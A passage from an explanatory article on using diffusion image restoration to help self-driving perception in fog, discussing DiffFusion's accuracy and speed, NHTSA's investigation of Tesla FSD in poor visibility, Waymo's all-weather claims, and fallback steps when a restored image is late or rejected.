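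The two restoration stages together raised the baseline's score in simulated fog from 44.6% to 69.9%. He et al. don't separate the effect of cleaning the image from that of adding lidar points, so the diffusion model's share of the gain is unknown. The restorer had also trained on degraded driving images, while the competing detectors had trained only on clear ones.

If the restorer adds a car that isn't there, the detector may draw a box around it, and the second network will then add lidar points inside that box. The lidar data would then seem to confirm the false detection. A safety check that compares camera and lidar data should therefore use the original lidar points.

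On an RTX 4090, DiffFusion processes 4.3 frames per second, compared with 6.2 for the baseline. Each frame takes about 233 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.2 metres. Restoration takes only about 66 of those milliseconds. WeatherDiff took about 300 times as long with the same number of steps. A faster graphics card can't explain a difference that large, and the DiffFusion paper doesn't report what else changed, so this speed needs independent confirmation.

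### Evidence from public roads

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in poor visibility since October 2024. The system relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

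NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to recognize conditions such as glare and airborne dust or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The document doesn't give the distance driven in such conditions, so readers can't calculate a crash rate.

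In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes it as still under way.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla are a useful checklist for anyone building such a system. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. It asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also requests material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the reasons for a 2024 change that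 turned one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter distinguishes between conditions that a car can clear, for instance with wipers or headlights, and those it can't. Restoration doesn't clear the view in this sense, even when the restored picture looks clear. Software that monitors visibility should therefore use the original image, because it may fail to detect the fog in the restored one.

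Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, radar and lidar together. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), an article by the company, describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements that keeps the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Waymo reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and testing on closed courses and in simulation. It also sets rules for when its cars may operate, based on local weather. These are the company's claims about its own product, and the article gives no detection scores or crash figures for snow.

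NHTSA's documents and Waymo's article do not mention image restoration, so they are not evidence that Tesla or Waymo uses a diffusion restorer, or that one would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### When a restoration is late or rejected

A live system needs a result for every frame, including those for which restoration fails. The safest arrangement is to run the detector on the original image as soon as it arrives and to treat the restored image as an optional addition with a fixed deadline. This requires a second run of the detector, which took about 23 milliseconds in Jiang and colleagues' test. If the restored image misses the deadline, or a check such as TaskGuard rejects it, the system can respond in this order:

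1. **Use the original image.** The detector's results on it are already available. Switching back and forth between original and restored images can itself make objects flicker, so the system should keep one choice for several frames unless a restoration is clearly harmful. It shouldn't treat a late result as current. After 0.22 seconds at 50 km/h, a parked car is 3 metres closer than the restored image shows.
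2. **Rely more on other sensors.** Radar may still report an object ahead when the camera can't identify it. The system doesn't need to know whether the object is a van or a bus to start braking.
3. **Slow down.** The stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see. With the same delay and braking as before, a detection range of 31 metres allows 50 km/h, 20 metres allows 39 km/h and 10 metres allows 26 km/h. The range should come from tests at the current visibility, for the objects that are hardest to detect. A range measured on cars is too optimistic for pedestrians.
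4. **Stop, or hand control to the driver.** A car that stops in its lane in fog is an obstacle for the traffic behind it, so the system has to begin while it can still find a place to pull over. Handing over also takes time, because the driver must notice the alert, look at the road and understand the situation before acting. At 50 km/h, an alert one second before impact leaves 14 metres, less than half of what the car in this example needs to stop even with no further delay for the driver.
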